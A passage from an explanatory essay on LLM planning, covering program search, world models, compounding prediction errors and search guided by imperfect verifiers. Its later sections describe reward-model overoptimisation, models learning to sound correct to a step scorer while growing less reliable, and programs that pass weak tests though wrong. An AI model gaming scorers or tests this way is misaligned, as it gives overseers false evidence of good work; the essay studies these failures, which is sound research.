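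A model can also improve at one part of planning without improving at another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models and longer reasoning brought better answers about whether an action is legal and what it changes, but helped little with judging which states are reachable or what every successful plan must pass through.

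In the best-fitting statistical model, the probabilities of success on the local and global parts of a question multiply, so a language model with a 95% chance on the local part and a 20% chance on the global part would answer correctly only 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues also told the language models to search systematically, using files to record states to explore, states already visited and dead ends. Eight models could use this set-up properly, and seven of them did no better with it than with an ordinary chain of thought. Instructions to search are therefore not enough if a model cannot identify which direction to search, although larger models might behave differently.

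Planning is also still unreliable in less structured settings. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests whether agents can find and combine tools from a very large collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 52%.

Kambhampati's demand for guarantees has held up better than the rest of the criticism. In Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, a model solved 245 of 360 tasks, but a separate program, VAL, had to identify which ones. A model's own reasoning cannot safely replace this check. Kambhampati calls reasoning traces "mumblings", and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes experiments from his laboratory in which replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not reduce a model's performance on a formal task.

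Better models therefore fit fairly easily into LLM-Modulo. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from Kambhampati's group, recommends using reasoning models to produce drafts because they do this better, though they still make mistakes. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also uses exact critics during training.

### Chollet's search over programs

François Chollet, the AI researcher who introduced the ARC test in 2019, divides the work in a similar way, but his system would search for a program instead of a plan. In his view, deep learning provides fast, approximate intuition, while a program can express a rule exactly. Program search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 100 building blocks, there are 10 billion possible five-block programs. If a trained network can narrow the choice to five plausible blocks at each point, only 3,125 remain. The network guides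 the search as AlphaZero's policy does, and running the programs checks them.

In ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described an attempt at the test that was close to Chollet's idea.

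1. He showed GPT-4o the example grids and asked it to reason about the rule and write a Python program for it.
2. He repeated this thousands of times per puzzle. For the most promising failures, he showed the model what its program had produced and asked for a correction. In total he collected about 8,000 programs per puzzle.
3. He ran every program on the example grids and favoured those that reproduced all the examples.
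4. He ran the selected programs on the new grid and used a vote among their answers to choose what to submit.

Greenblatt reported about 50% on the test's public evaluation puzzles. Generating many programs works only when the model has a large enough chance of writing a correct one. If GPT-4o has a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt, 8,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct program. If the chance is one in a million, they will include one less than 1% of the time.

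The examples are also a weaker critic than VAL, because a program can fit all of them without following the intended rule. Suppose the rule is to mirror the grid from left to right, and every example grid happens to look the same when flipped top to bottom. A program that rotates the grid by 180 degrees will then pass all the examples but may fail on the new grid.

In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 88% with far more computation, without a hand-built search over Python programs. Chollet took this as a sign of progress. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, but he guessed that it was searching over programs written in ordinary language, perhaps somewhat as AlphaZero searches over moves. A month later Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, announced Ndea, a lab to develop program search guided by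 deep learning.

### Where the formal model comes from

An exact critic needs an exact statement of the task. ARC provides examples and Blocksworld has a complete set of rules, but no PDDL file describes how to run a hospital. Where such a file already exists, the guarantee is strongest but the LLM seems least necessary, because Kambhampati and colleagues agree that an ordinary planner can be far more efficient than their loop.

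Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a set of critics can cover problems too varied for any single planner. In planning a space mission, for example, separate specialists and programs each check their own part of the plan and confirm that they found no problems. A critic can also be a simulator written as code. In a travel-planning test, the researchers turned budget limits and common-sense requirements into critics, and the loop did about six times as well as the baselines, though the best earlier method with GPT-3.5 Turbo had passed only 0.7% of the time.

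LLMs can also help write the formal model. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) surveys several systems that do this. In one, LLM+P, the LLM translates a description of the problem into PDDL, a classical planner solves it, and the LLM translates the plan back into natural language. Studies in the survey found that LLMs are better at this translation than at planning, but errors in the PDDL carry over into the plan. Some systems therefore generate several versions of the PDDL, or send the LLM's first attempt to validation programs and human experts for correction.

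La Malfa and colleagues' system did very well on standard planning domains, but on everyday scheduling and travel problems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did not clearly do better with it than without it. Adding the system moved GPT-5.4's score from 83% to 85% on calendar problems and from 85% to 81% on meeting problems, differences too small to mean much with 50 problems per run.

Kambhampati and colleagues would have a human expert review the formal model once per domain, after which it could be reused for any number of problems. This is much less work than checking every plan, but it is also the hardest step to automate. A syntax checker will find a missing bracket, but noticing that the file should have listed C as fragile requires knowledge of the blocks themselves.

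## Whether language models predict consequences well enough to plan with

Most tasks outside games and planning exercises have no exact rules or formal model, so a search has to rely on a language model's predictions.

To predict consequences well enough to plan with, a language model must represent how a world is structured, as a map represents a city, and reliably predict the result of an action many times in a row. The term "world model" tends to blur these two abilities. A system can be good at the first and still fail at the second, as research on taxi routes in New York shows.

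### A map of Manhattan

A network trained only to continue sequences can learn to represent what produces them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) gives the example of Othello-GPT, which was trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello and learned a representation of the game.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues looked for a world model in networks trained only on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a start, a destination and a series of turns, such as "N, NW, E". The most accurate network, which trained on random routes, made legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from its routes looked little like Manhattan, and the network navigated much worse when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that the network predicted turns well despite having an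 incoherent world model.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside this network after all. Nearly all of the 4,516 intersections had a recognisable representation. When the researchers activated the representation of one intersection and entered a turn, that of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 77% of the streets they tested. They could also change the network's internal position to a spot beside the destination and get it to turn as if it were there, which is evidence that it uses the map.

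The network is weak at tracking the taxi's position. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the taxi's current intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger. The network then proposes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection but is illegal at the taxi's actual position. The signal weakened sharply on long rides that were still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of training but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. In that test, the network reached its destination on 81% of rides and made an illegal turn on 8.5%. Illegal turns became much less likely when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the current intersection or removed the interference from others.

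The size of the network and the length of the test rides may also explain part of the original failure. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from more layers. Its test included only rides that required planning no further ahead than those in training, so that poor planning would not be mistaken for a faulty map.

An accurate model of its environment is little help to a planner that loses track of the current state in unfamiliar situations. Search creates many such situations because it tries actions that nobody took in the training data.

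Vafa and colleagues returned to the question in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which tested how networks extrapolate from a small amount of new information. A network trained on the orbits of planets predicted orbits well, but the forces it inferred in a new task did not follow Newton's law. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat two positions alike if both allowed the same next moves. This shortcut is harmless for predicting one legal move, but it can mislead a search that looks five moves ahead, because positions with the same legal moves now may have different ones a turn later.

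Each of these networks learned a single narrow task from scratch, so they are weak evidence about general-purpose LLMs. But they do show that predicting the next step accurately doesn't guarantee accurate predictions further ahead.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability p. If its errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that n predictions in a row are all correct is pⁿ.

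| Accuracy per step | 10 steps all correct | 100 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is 99% accurate therefore seems good enough for ten-step plans and poor for hundred-step ones. But both assumptions are questionable.

Real errors tend to cluster, so average accuracy alone doesn't determine how far ahead a planner can look. A model with 99% average accuracy per step could get every step wrong in 1% of tasks and every step right in the rest, in which case 99% of its hundred-step predictions would be entirely correct.

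The second assumption fails once the system can observe the real world. A planner that replans after every action, as LeCun's does, starts each new plan from the state it has just observed. Over 100 actions, a 99% accurate model will mispredict about one result. But the next observation reveals the mistake, and if recovering from it takes two extra actions, the whole task takes about 102. Errors multiply only within a single lookahead, and a five-step lookahead is entirely correct about 95% of the time.

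Replanning cannot help when a mistake can't be undone. If one misprediction in ten causes an irreversible failure, the system completes 100 actions without such a failure about 90% of the time.

Search also tends to select errors that make a plan look better than it is, because it compares many predicted futures and picks the most attractive. The simple calculation leaves this out. Suppose one prediction in a thousand contains such an error. A single ten-step plan has a 1% chance of including one. Among 100 such plans with no steps in common, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and the search may well choose that plan.

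A result in reinforcement learning theory, the simulation lemma, limits how much a planner can lose by relying on an imperfect model. Let ε be the largest probability, across all the situations and actions that the plans could reach, that the predicted next state differs from the real one. Let H be the number of steps in a plan, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. After t steps, the predicted and real futures have separated with probability at most tε. From then on, the estimate can be wrong by at most 1 per step. Adding this up over the whole plan gives

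error in a plan's estimated value ≤ ε × (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = ε × H(H − 1) / 2

The planner picks the plan with the highest estimated value. It may have overrated that plan by this amount and underrated the truly best plan by the same amount, so the two errors add:

loss from planning with the model ≤ ε × H(H − 1)

The possible loss grows in proportion to the one-step error, ε, and roughly with the square of the horizon, H. With ε = 0.01 and ten steps, the planner can lose at most 0.9 of a possible 10 points. With 100 steps, it can lose up to 99 of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. To keep the possible loss at about 9%, a planner that looks ten times further ahead needs a model with about a tenth of the error. When only final success counts, the bound is 2εH, which grows only linearly with the horizon.

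The lemma describes the worst case, in which everything after the first error is lost. Its strictest requirement is that ε must limit the error in every situation the search reaches, whereas a benchmark measures average accuracy over the situations its designers collected.

### Tests of language models as simulators

The first systematic measurement was discouraging. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. They gave it a game's rules, the current state and an action, and asked it to predict the next state. When the action should have changed the state, GPT-4 predicted the whole new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time.

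GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77% of the direct effects of actions, such as a tap being on after someone turns it on, but at most 50% of the changes that followed without further action, such as a cup in the sink filling with water. Most mistakes involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge. On five games where GPT-4 had done particularly badly, four of the researchers averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4.

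Wang and colleagues calculated that at 59.9% accuracy, fewer than 1% of ten-step simulations would be correct. The calculation assumes that something changes at every step. When nothing was supposed to change, GPT-4's accuracy reached 74%.

Training on the right data greatly improves a model's predictions. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded tens of thousands of attempts by GPT-4o at text-based tasks, then trained small open models on these records to predict how each environment would respond. The table compares the best general model, given three examples, with a trained 7-billion-parameter model. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly.

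| Environment | Best general model | Trained 7B model | Plans that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 71% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66% | 79% | 67% |
| StableToolBench (calls to online tools) | 0% | 49% | not tested |

The last column shows accuracy over whole tasks. An agent worked through a task inside the simulator, then the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. A figure of 96% means the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as the agent did when it worked in the real environment from the start.

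In TextWorld, the simulator is better than its one-step accuracy suggests. If every mismatch ruined a plan, only about 18% of five-step plans would work. Nearly all five-step plans did work, partly because a mismatch can be just a different description of the same state. In WebShop, one-step accuracy was higher, but far fewer plans made in the simulator worked on the real site. GPT-5 completed 51% of the shopping tasks on the real site, but only 31% when it planned inside the simulator.

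The shop simulator had to invent search results, which can't be predicted from a query alone. When Li and colleagues started it with real search results, the share of GPT-4o's plans that carried over rose from 56% to nearly 100%. In the household and science tasks, they had given the simulator a full description of the starting state, possibly including objects the agent couldn't see. The 99% figure therefore applies to closed worlds where the simulator has most of the relevant facts.

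The simulators also did worse with weaker agents, because they had learned from GPT-4o's behaviour and weaker agents took odder actions. In one SciWorld experiment, only 49% of GPT-4o-mini's successes carried over. Training on the same number of attempts from four different agents raised this to 81%. This weakness matters for planning, as the simulation lemma implies, because a search also tries actions that a competent agent would avoid.

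Newer general-purpose models have not closed the gap. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested them on 2,170 steps from real agent sessions in seven kinds of software environment. Each model received the session history and the agent's next action, and had to predict the environment's response. Another LLM compared each prediction with the real response and scored the prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The table gives the scores for four of the seven kinds of environment and the average for all seven, on a scale from 0 to 100.

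| Model | Web search | Command line | Software engineering | Web pages | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.2 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 52.8 | 54.6 |

These scores are a judge's marks, not percentages of correct predictions, so they cannot be used as p in the formula pⁿ. The Qwen team also designed the benchmark, and its own model came first by less than half a point. The pattern across domains is more informative. All the models did worst at simulating a search engine, where the right answer depends on facts about the current web, and judges from three companies all rated factual accuracy lowest of the five qualities. Special training raised the Qwen model's average only four points above its base model's.

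A prediction can also score well and still mislead a planner. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a predicted web page closely resembled the real one but omitted the product the agent was looking for. A rougher description that mentioned the product would have been more useful. Some researchers therefore reward a simulator when its prediction leads an agent to the same decision as the real page would.

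### Searching real websites and imagined ones

An agent can avoid predicting consequences if it can try actions and then undo them. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, using resettable copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. GPT-4o proposed up to five actions, a program carried them out, and GPT-4o judged from screenshots how promising the results were. The program continued from the best page so far and examined up to 20 pages before committing to a course of action. To return to an earlier page, it reset the site and repeated the actions that had led there.

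Search raised the success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on 910 tasks that required looking at images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on 812 tasks from a related test. Both results are low by current standards. An experiment with 200 tasks shows how much each extra step of lookahead contributed.

| Steps of lookahead (five actions at each) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 24.5% |
| 1 | 32.0% |
| 2 | 35.0% |
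| 3 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 37.0% |

More than half of the gain came from the first step and more than four-fifths from the first two, though Koh and colleagues limited every search to 20 pages, which restricted what the deeper searches could explore. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a world model that is reliable for only two steps could still be useful. Accurate consequences were not enough for the agent to complete most tasks, however. It observed them on the sites themselves, but its success rate was only 43.5% even when the benchmark's own success signal replaced GPT-4o's judgement.

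Backtracking in a real environment is slow and often impossible. For example, an agent that places an order to see what happens has made a real purchase, which it may not be able to undo. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking such actions during the search or training a world model to simulate them.

WebDreamer, the system in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), uses an LLM to describe how the page would change after each candidate action, instead of visiting the pages to find out. The system scores the descriptions, carries out the most promising action on the real site and repeats this from the resulting page. On three benchmarks, it did substantially better than agents that acted without looking ahead. It was competitive with tree search that visited the real sites, and four to five times as efficient.

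The system's predictions became less useful the further ahead it looked. Short descriptions of what would change were good enough for comparing immediate actions, but they deteriorated faster over longer horizons than the other formats the researchers tested. Results from 2026 suggest that the useful range is still short. The survey by Li and colleagues describes R-WoM, a system that gives the LLM relevant tutorials before it imagines a sequence of actions on a computer. Even with this help, the predictions were useful for only about three steps.

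Predicting consequences may be most valuable just before an irreversible action. In WebShop, an agent's attempt ends when it makes a purchase. Li and colleagues had their trained simulator predict the outcome of each purchase, and the agent bought the item only if the simulator predicted success. With up to four checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. GPT-4-turbo's rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks but only to 26% with up to 50, possibly because repeated rejections led it into situations that the simulator predicted poorly.

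The same drift affects agents that train inside a simulator. As they explore states the simulator never learned about, its responses become less like those of the real environment. One remedy is to keep the facts in a database and require the simulator to use it. This restores some of the exactness of a game's rules, but a person or program has to build the database first.

### Writing the simulator as code

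Another remedy is to have the LLM write a program that simulates the environment, so that the search calls the program instead of the LLM. Early attempts were unreliable. According to *ByteSized32* (2023), GPT-4 could write small text games about everyday tasks, but only 51% of three-step action sequences in them were physically realistic. In one game, for example, the player had to put the soil back into a hole before placing the treasure in it.

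Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, added a way to test each program against reality.

1. The LLM reads a description of the environment and writes Python code that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the reward and whether the task is over.
2. The system runs the code on recorded examples of what really happened and counts the correct predictions.
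3. The LLM sees an error message or a wrong prediction and revises the code. Monte Carlo tree search decides which version to work on next, and whether to add lines, improve predictions or fix a bug.
4. When the code reproduces every example or the budget runs out, a planner uses the best version as its world model.

Dainese and colleagues had an LLM write code to predict the consequences of actions in 18 standard control tasks, most with only about ten recorded attempts to learn from. Running the code was ten thousand to a million times faster than asking an LLM for each prediction. If an LLM took one second per prediction, a search with 800 simulations would take over 13 minutes per action, while the code would take less than a tenth of a second. When the code was accurate, planning with it worked as well as planning with the real environment.

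Errors don't accumulate when the code is exact, so the search can look as far ahead as its budget allows. Faulty code makes the same mistake every time it reaches the same situation, and a search may exploit that mistake. Checking the code against the recorded examples reveals the mistake only if they include that situation.

The accuracy score can also hide errors in predicting the next state, because it gives equal weight to the next state, the reward and the signal that the task is over. Code that always gets the reward and the signal right but predicts only 70% of next states correctly scores (0.7 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 90%. If the errors were independent, its predicted state after ten steps would be right less than 3% of the time.

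Lehrach and colleagues (2025), whose work the survey by Li and colleagues describes, came closest to AlphaZero's setup, in which the search uses a game's exact rules. They had an LLM translate the rules of games from ordinary language into Python, then ran Monte Carlo tree search on the resulting code. This method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on most of the games they tested.

This approach depends on rules that code can express. Dainese and colleagues assumed that the environment is deterministic and fully observable, and that a written description explains how it works. A board game has such a description even if it involves dice or hidden cards, but a negotiation does not.

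An agent can sometimes find the rules for itself. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025), a model with only 4 billion parameters played three small puzzle games without being told how they worked. Every few games, it reviewed its play and revised a set of rules written in plain English. It used these rules to predict the result of each possible move. It won up to 97% of its games of Frozen Lake, 84% of Sokoban and 54% of Minesweeper.

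In Minesweeper, the same model without further training won only 26% of games even when given the correct rules. The comparison overstates the value of discovering rules, because the successful agent also trained on the results of its games. But a version that trained without writing down rules hardly improved, so the written rules helped. Frozen Lake and Minesweeper have only a few rules each, and discovering the rules of an office or a laboratory would be far harder.

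### Whether general agents must contain a world model

*Qwen-AgentWorld* summarises a theorem by Richens and colleagues (2025) as showing that any agent that can generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. This seems to settle part of the argument in advance.

An agent's choices can reveal its predictions. Suppose an agent can choose either the goal that a door sticks at most three times in the next ten attempts to open it, or the goal that it sticks more often. If the agent reliably picks the more achievable goal, it must have some estimate of how often the door sticks. An observer can work out that estimate by changing the number three and watching when the agent switches goals. An agent that succeeds at enough such goals reveals how its whole environment responds to its actions, even if no part of the agent is labelled a world model.

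This counts against the idea that a general agent needs no knowledge of consequences. It doesn't show that today's LLMs have enough, because the theorem applies only to agents that already succeed at a wide range of goals. An LLM that fails at many long tasks may have a world model too inaccurate to plan with, or no model of the relevant part of the world.

The theorem also does not establish how an agent should use its world model. The knowledge may be spread through the agent's policy, where an external search cannot easily use it, and the agent may act well without simulating outcomes step by step. The theorem therefore does not imply that an agent should use AlphaZero's kind of search or LeCun's kind of model.

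An experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* suggests that learning to predict consequences can help an agent even without a separate search. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how software environments respond to single actions, then tested it as an agent without further training. Its success rate on a set of command-line tasks rose from 33% to 40%. Its score on a test of calling software functions, which the training had not covered, rose from 62% to 71%. The team attributes the gains to the model having learned to anticipate results before acting, which would mean that it uses its world model within its chain of thought.

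## Whether the search can tell a good plan from a bad one

A search program has to predict the consequences of actions and recognise which of the outcomes it has found is best. In Go, the rules determine who has won once the game ends. Elsewhere, a search usually depends on a scorer that makes mistakes, such as a set of software tests, a network that imitates human preferences, or another language model. Koh and colleagues' web agent saw the real consequences of its actions whether GPT-4o or the benchmark's own success signal scored them, but it completed more tasks with the benchmark's signal.

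Search magnifies a scorer's faults, just as it favours a world model's flattering errors. Suppose each plan's score is its true quality plus a random error. A plan can come first because it is good or because the error happened to favour it, and the winner usually owes something to both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show how the two divide when quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve:

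real share of the winner's lead = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If plan quality and scoring error each have a standard deviation of one point, half of the winning plan's lead over the average score comes from quality and half from error. With 10 candidates, the winner's score overstates its quality by about 1.1 points on average. The overstatement grows to 1.8 points with 100 candidates and 2.7 with 10,000. Widening the search still improves the chosen plan, but its quality rises only half as much as its score. Scorers with less regular errors can mislead the search more.

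### A limit that more candidates cannot lift

Many verifiers only accept or reject an answer. Suppose 1% of a model's candidates are right, and the verifier accepts all of those but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it would accept the 100 right ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about 34% of the accepted answers would be right. Sampling a million candidates would not change that proportion. If the verifier accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, about 10 wrong ones would pass and the proportion would rise to about 91%.

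Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that submits one of its accepted answers at random:

chance of success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here *a* is the chance that a candidate is both right and accepted, *s* is the chance that it is accepted, right or wrong, and *N* is the number of candidates. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Candidates | At least one is right | Success, 2% false acceptances | Success, 0.1% false acceptances |
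|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% | 61% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 34% | 91% |

With ten candidates, the worse verifier does nearly as well as a perfect one, so a small trial wouldn't show what happens at 1,000. The ceiling also depends on how hard the problem is. With the same verifier, it would be 85% if 10% of candidates were right, but 5% if only one in a thousand were. Legg wanted search to find rare ideas like Move 37, and a slightly lenient verifier fails worst when the right candidates are rare.

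Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the problem in programming. They had language models write dozens or hundreds of programs for each of many simple tasks, then ran those that passed the ordinary tests through a much larger hidden set. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

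Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden ones more often. Some of these models could therefore never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs they wrote. When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm from a wrong program as four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in that experiment. Easy tasks are solved in the first few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where false passes are more common.

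Current models write far fewer wrong programs than those of 2024, which raises the limit on how well search can do. But Iyengar found on three programming benchmarks that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests, which makes them harder to catch.

Different judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of checking each answer twice. If two independent checks each accepted 2% of wrong answers, together they would accept only 0.04%, and the ceiling in the example would rise from 34% to 96%. But on a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. According to Iyengar, a majority vote raises the ceiling only if it increases the acceptance of right answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. Real judges met this condition on a set of science questions but not on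 the mathematics problems.

Extra software tests can also share a mistake. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming tasks that contained a false premise. A model wrote the tests used to choose among 64 candidate programs. On one benchmark, raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often the system passed over a correct program, and on another it reduced the rate by only about three percentage points. The paper attributes these errors to contaminated evidence rather than too few tests.

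### When more search makes the result worse

Stroebl and colleagues' extra attempts did harm when wrong programs carried a high penalty. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that a wider search can also lower the quality of the answer it selects, even when bad answers carry no extra penalty. They studied reward models, networks trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people to supply the "true" rewards. They then trained smaller reward models on its preference labels for about 90,000 pairs of answers.

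The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model, either by reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With both methods, the true reward rose, reached a peak and fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For the best of n answers, the results followed a simple curve:

true reward = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

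The distance d measures how far the selection has moved from the answers the language model would normally give. The coefficient α reflects how much real quality the scorer detects, and β reflects how quickly its faults outweigh that benefit as d grows. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the true reward would be 0.83 with 10 answers, peak at 1.00 with about 150, then fall to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it in a test with up to 60,000.

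A likely explanation for the decline is that a wide search turns up answers unlike anything in the scorer's training data, and the scorer badly overrates some of them. Ordinary random error cannot explain the decline, because under the bell-curve assumptions the true reward keeps rising with the score. Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results.

More data helps only slowly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true rewards and up to 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit for a simplified version of the problem:

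gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is how far optimisation may move the model from its usual answers, M is the number of comparisons, p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is how much response quality varies. The smaller of the two terms in braces sets the limit, so once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. In the experiments, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of log M. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would increase the gain by only about 40%.

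The trend also persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the preference labels. This fits an argument, cited in the introduction to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), that noisy verifiers may be tolerable. The introduction also cites opposing evidence that systematic errors affect results in ways an error rate does not predict. Both can be true because random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples (an assumption behind AlphaZero's averaging), while optimisation can repeatedly exploit a consistent mistake.

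Developers can reduce the effect of scoring errors by giving the scorer less influence. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a method that multiplies the language model's own probability for an answer by the verifier's score raised to a chosen power. If the verifier overrates a wrong answer by 50%, that answer gets 1.5 times the weight it should have at a power of 1, and about five times at a power of 4. The paper recommends setting the power according to how much the developer trusts the verifier.

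### Judging unfinished plans

Tree search is harder than choosing among finished answers because it requires deciding which partial plans deserve more work. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) studied how accurate a judge must be for tree search to be worthwhile. They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries and short programs for school mathematics, and compared tree search with choosing the best of several finished answers and with repeatedly revising an answer. They built an artificial judge that had access to the correct results and reversed its scores at a rate they set.

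Tree search did worse than both simpler methods when the judge was at most 80% accurate, and began to beat them at about 90%. An error early in the tree can make the whole search fail, because the search may commit to a bad branch and hardly look at the others. A judge's errors also compound, as a world model's do. If the errors are independent, a judge that is right 90% of the time gets five decisions in a row right only 59% of the time.

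Chen and colleagues then tested real judges by showing them one correct and one incorrect program and checking which got the higher score.

| Judge | Spider (database queries) | Bird (harder database queries) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58% | 49% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77% | 76% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown the results of running the code | 90% | 89% | 77% |

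The last row shows how much an outside check can help. But even when the judges were given these results, tree search had no statistically significant advantage over choosing the best finished answer. With a perfect judge, tree search solved 76% of the Spider problems, compared with 71% for the simpler method. The 90% threshold comes from an old generator and a few narrow tasks, so the exact number may not hold for current systems. Their results should still depend on the judge, since every tree search needs a way to choose which branches to drop.

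In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) examined how widening this kind of search affects its results. Their program extended several partial solutions at each step and kept those that a learned scorer rated highest. They compared this with writing the same number of complete solutions independently. One of their scorers was an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer, much like AlphaZero's value function.

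The table gives the search's lead over independent attempts, in percentage points, for this scorer and the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeekMath. A negative number means the search did worse.

| Competition problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +12 | −3 |
| Level 3 | +21 | −16 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7 | −24 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1 | −33 |

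The scorer improved narrow searches but made wide ones worse because it kept discarding good branches. In 77–89% of failed searches with this scorer, the program had produced a partial solution that could have led to the right answer, then dropped it. The losses were largest on hard and unfamiliar problems, where search would be most useful.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to search because Yu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions was correct. Someone using independent attempts would still need a reliable way to pick the correct one. But the result shows that a faulty scorer can remove correct solutions before any final check.

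Yu and colleagues' other scorer was a process reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of model as estimating the probability that a step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. This gives a search much earlier feedback than scoring the final answer does. On the hardest problems, however, Yu and colleagues' search with a process reward model fell 38 points behind at 32 solutions.

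These models are hard to train partly because their labels are either costly or unreliable. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes how researchers first paid people to mark each step, which worked better than scoring only final answers but was expensive. A later method, Math-Shepherd, completes the solution several times from a given step and labels the step based on the results. A step with an arithmetic slip looks partly right if the model recovers in three of eight continuations. A correct step towards a very hard proof may look worthless because all eight continuations fail.

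Labels from an LLM judge have since proved better than these estimates, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that filtering by consensus makes automatic labels more reliable. But a model can still exploit the scorer. If the scorer rewards steps that merely look plausible, the model can learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that replacing an exact check of the answer with combined step scores makes this much more likely, which matches DeepSeek's experience in training R1. The survey also describes a safer method, which rewards good reasoning only when the final program is correct.

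### Language models as judges

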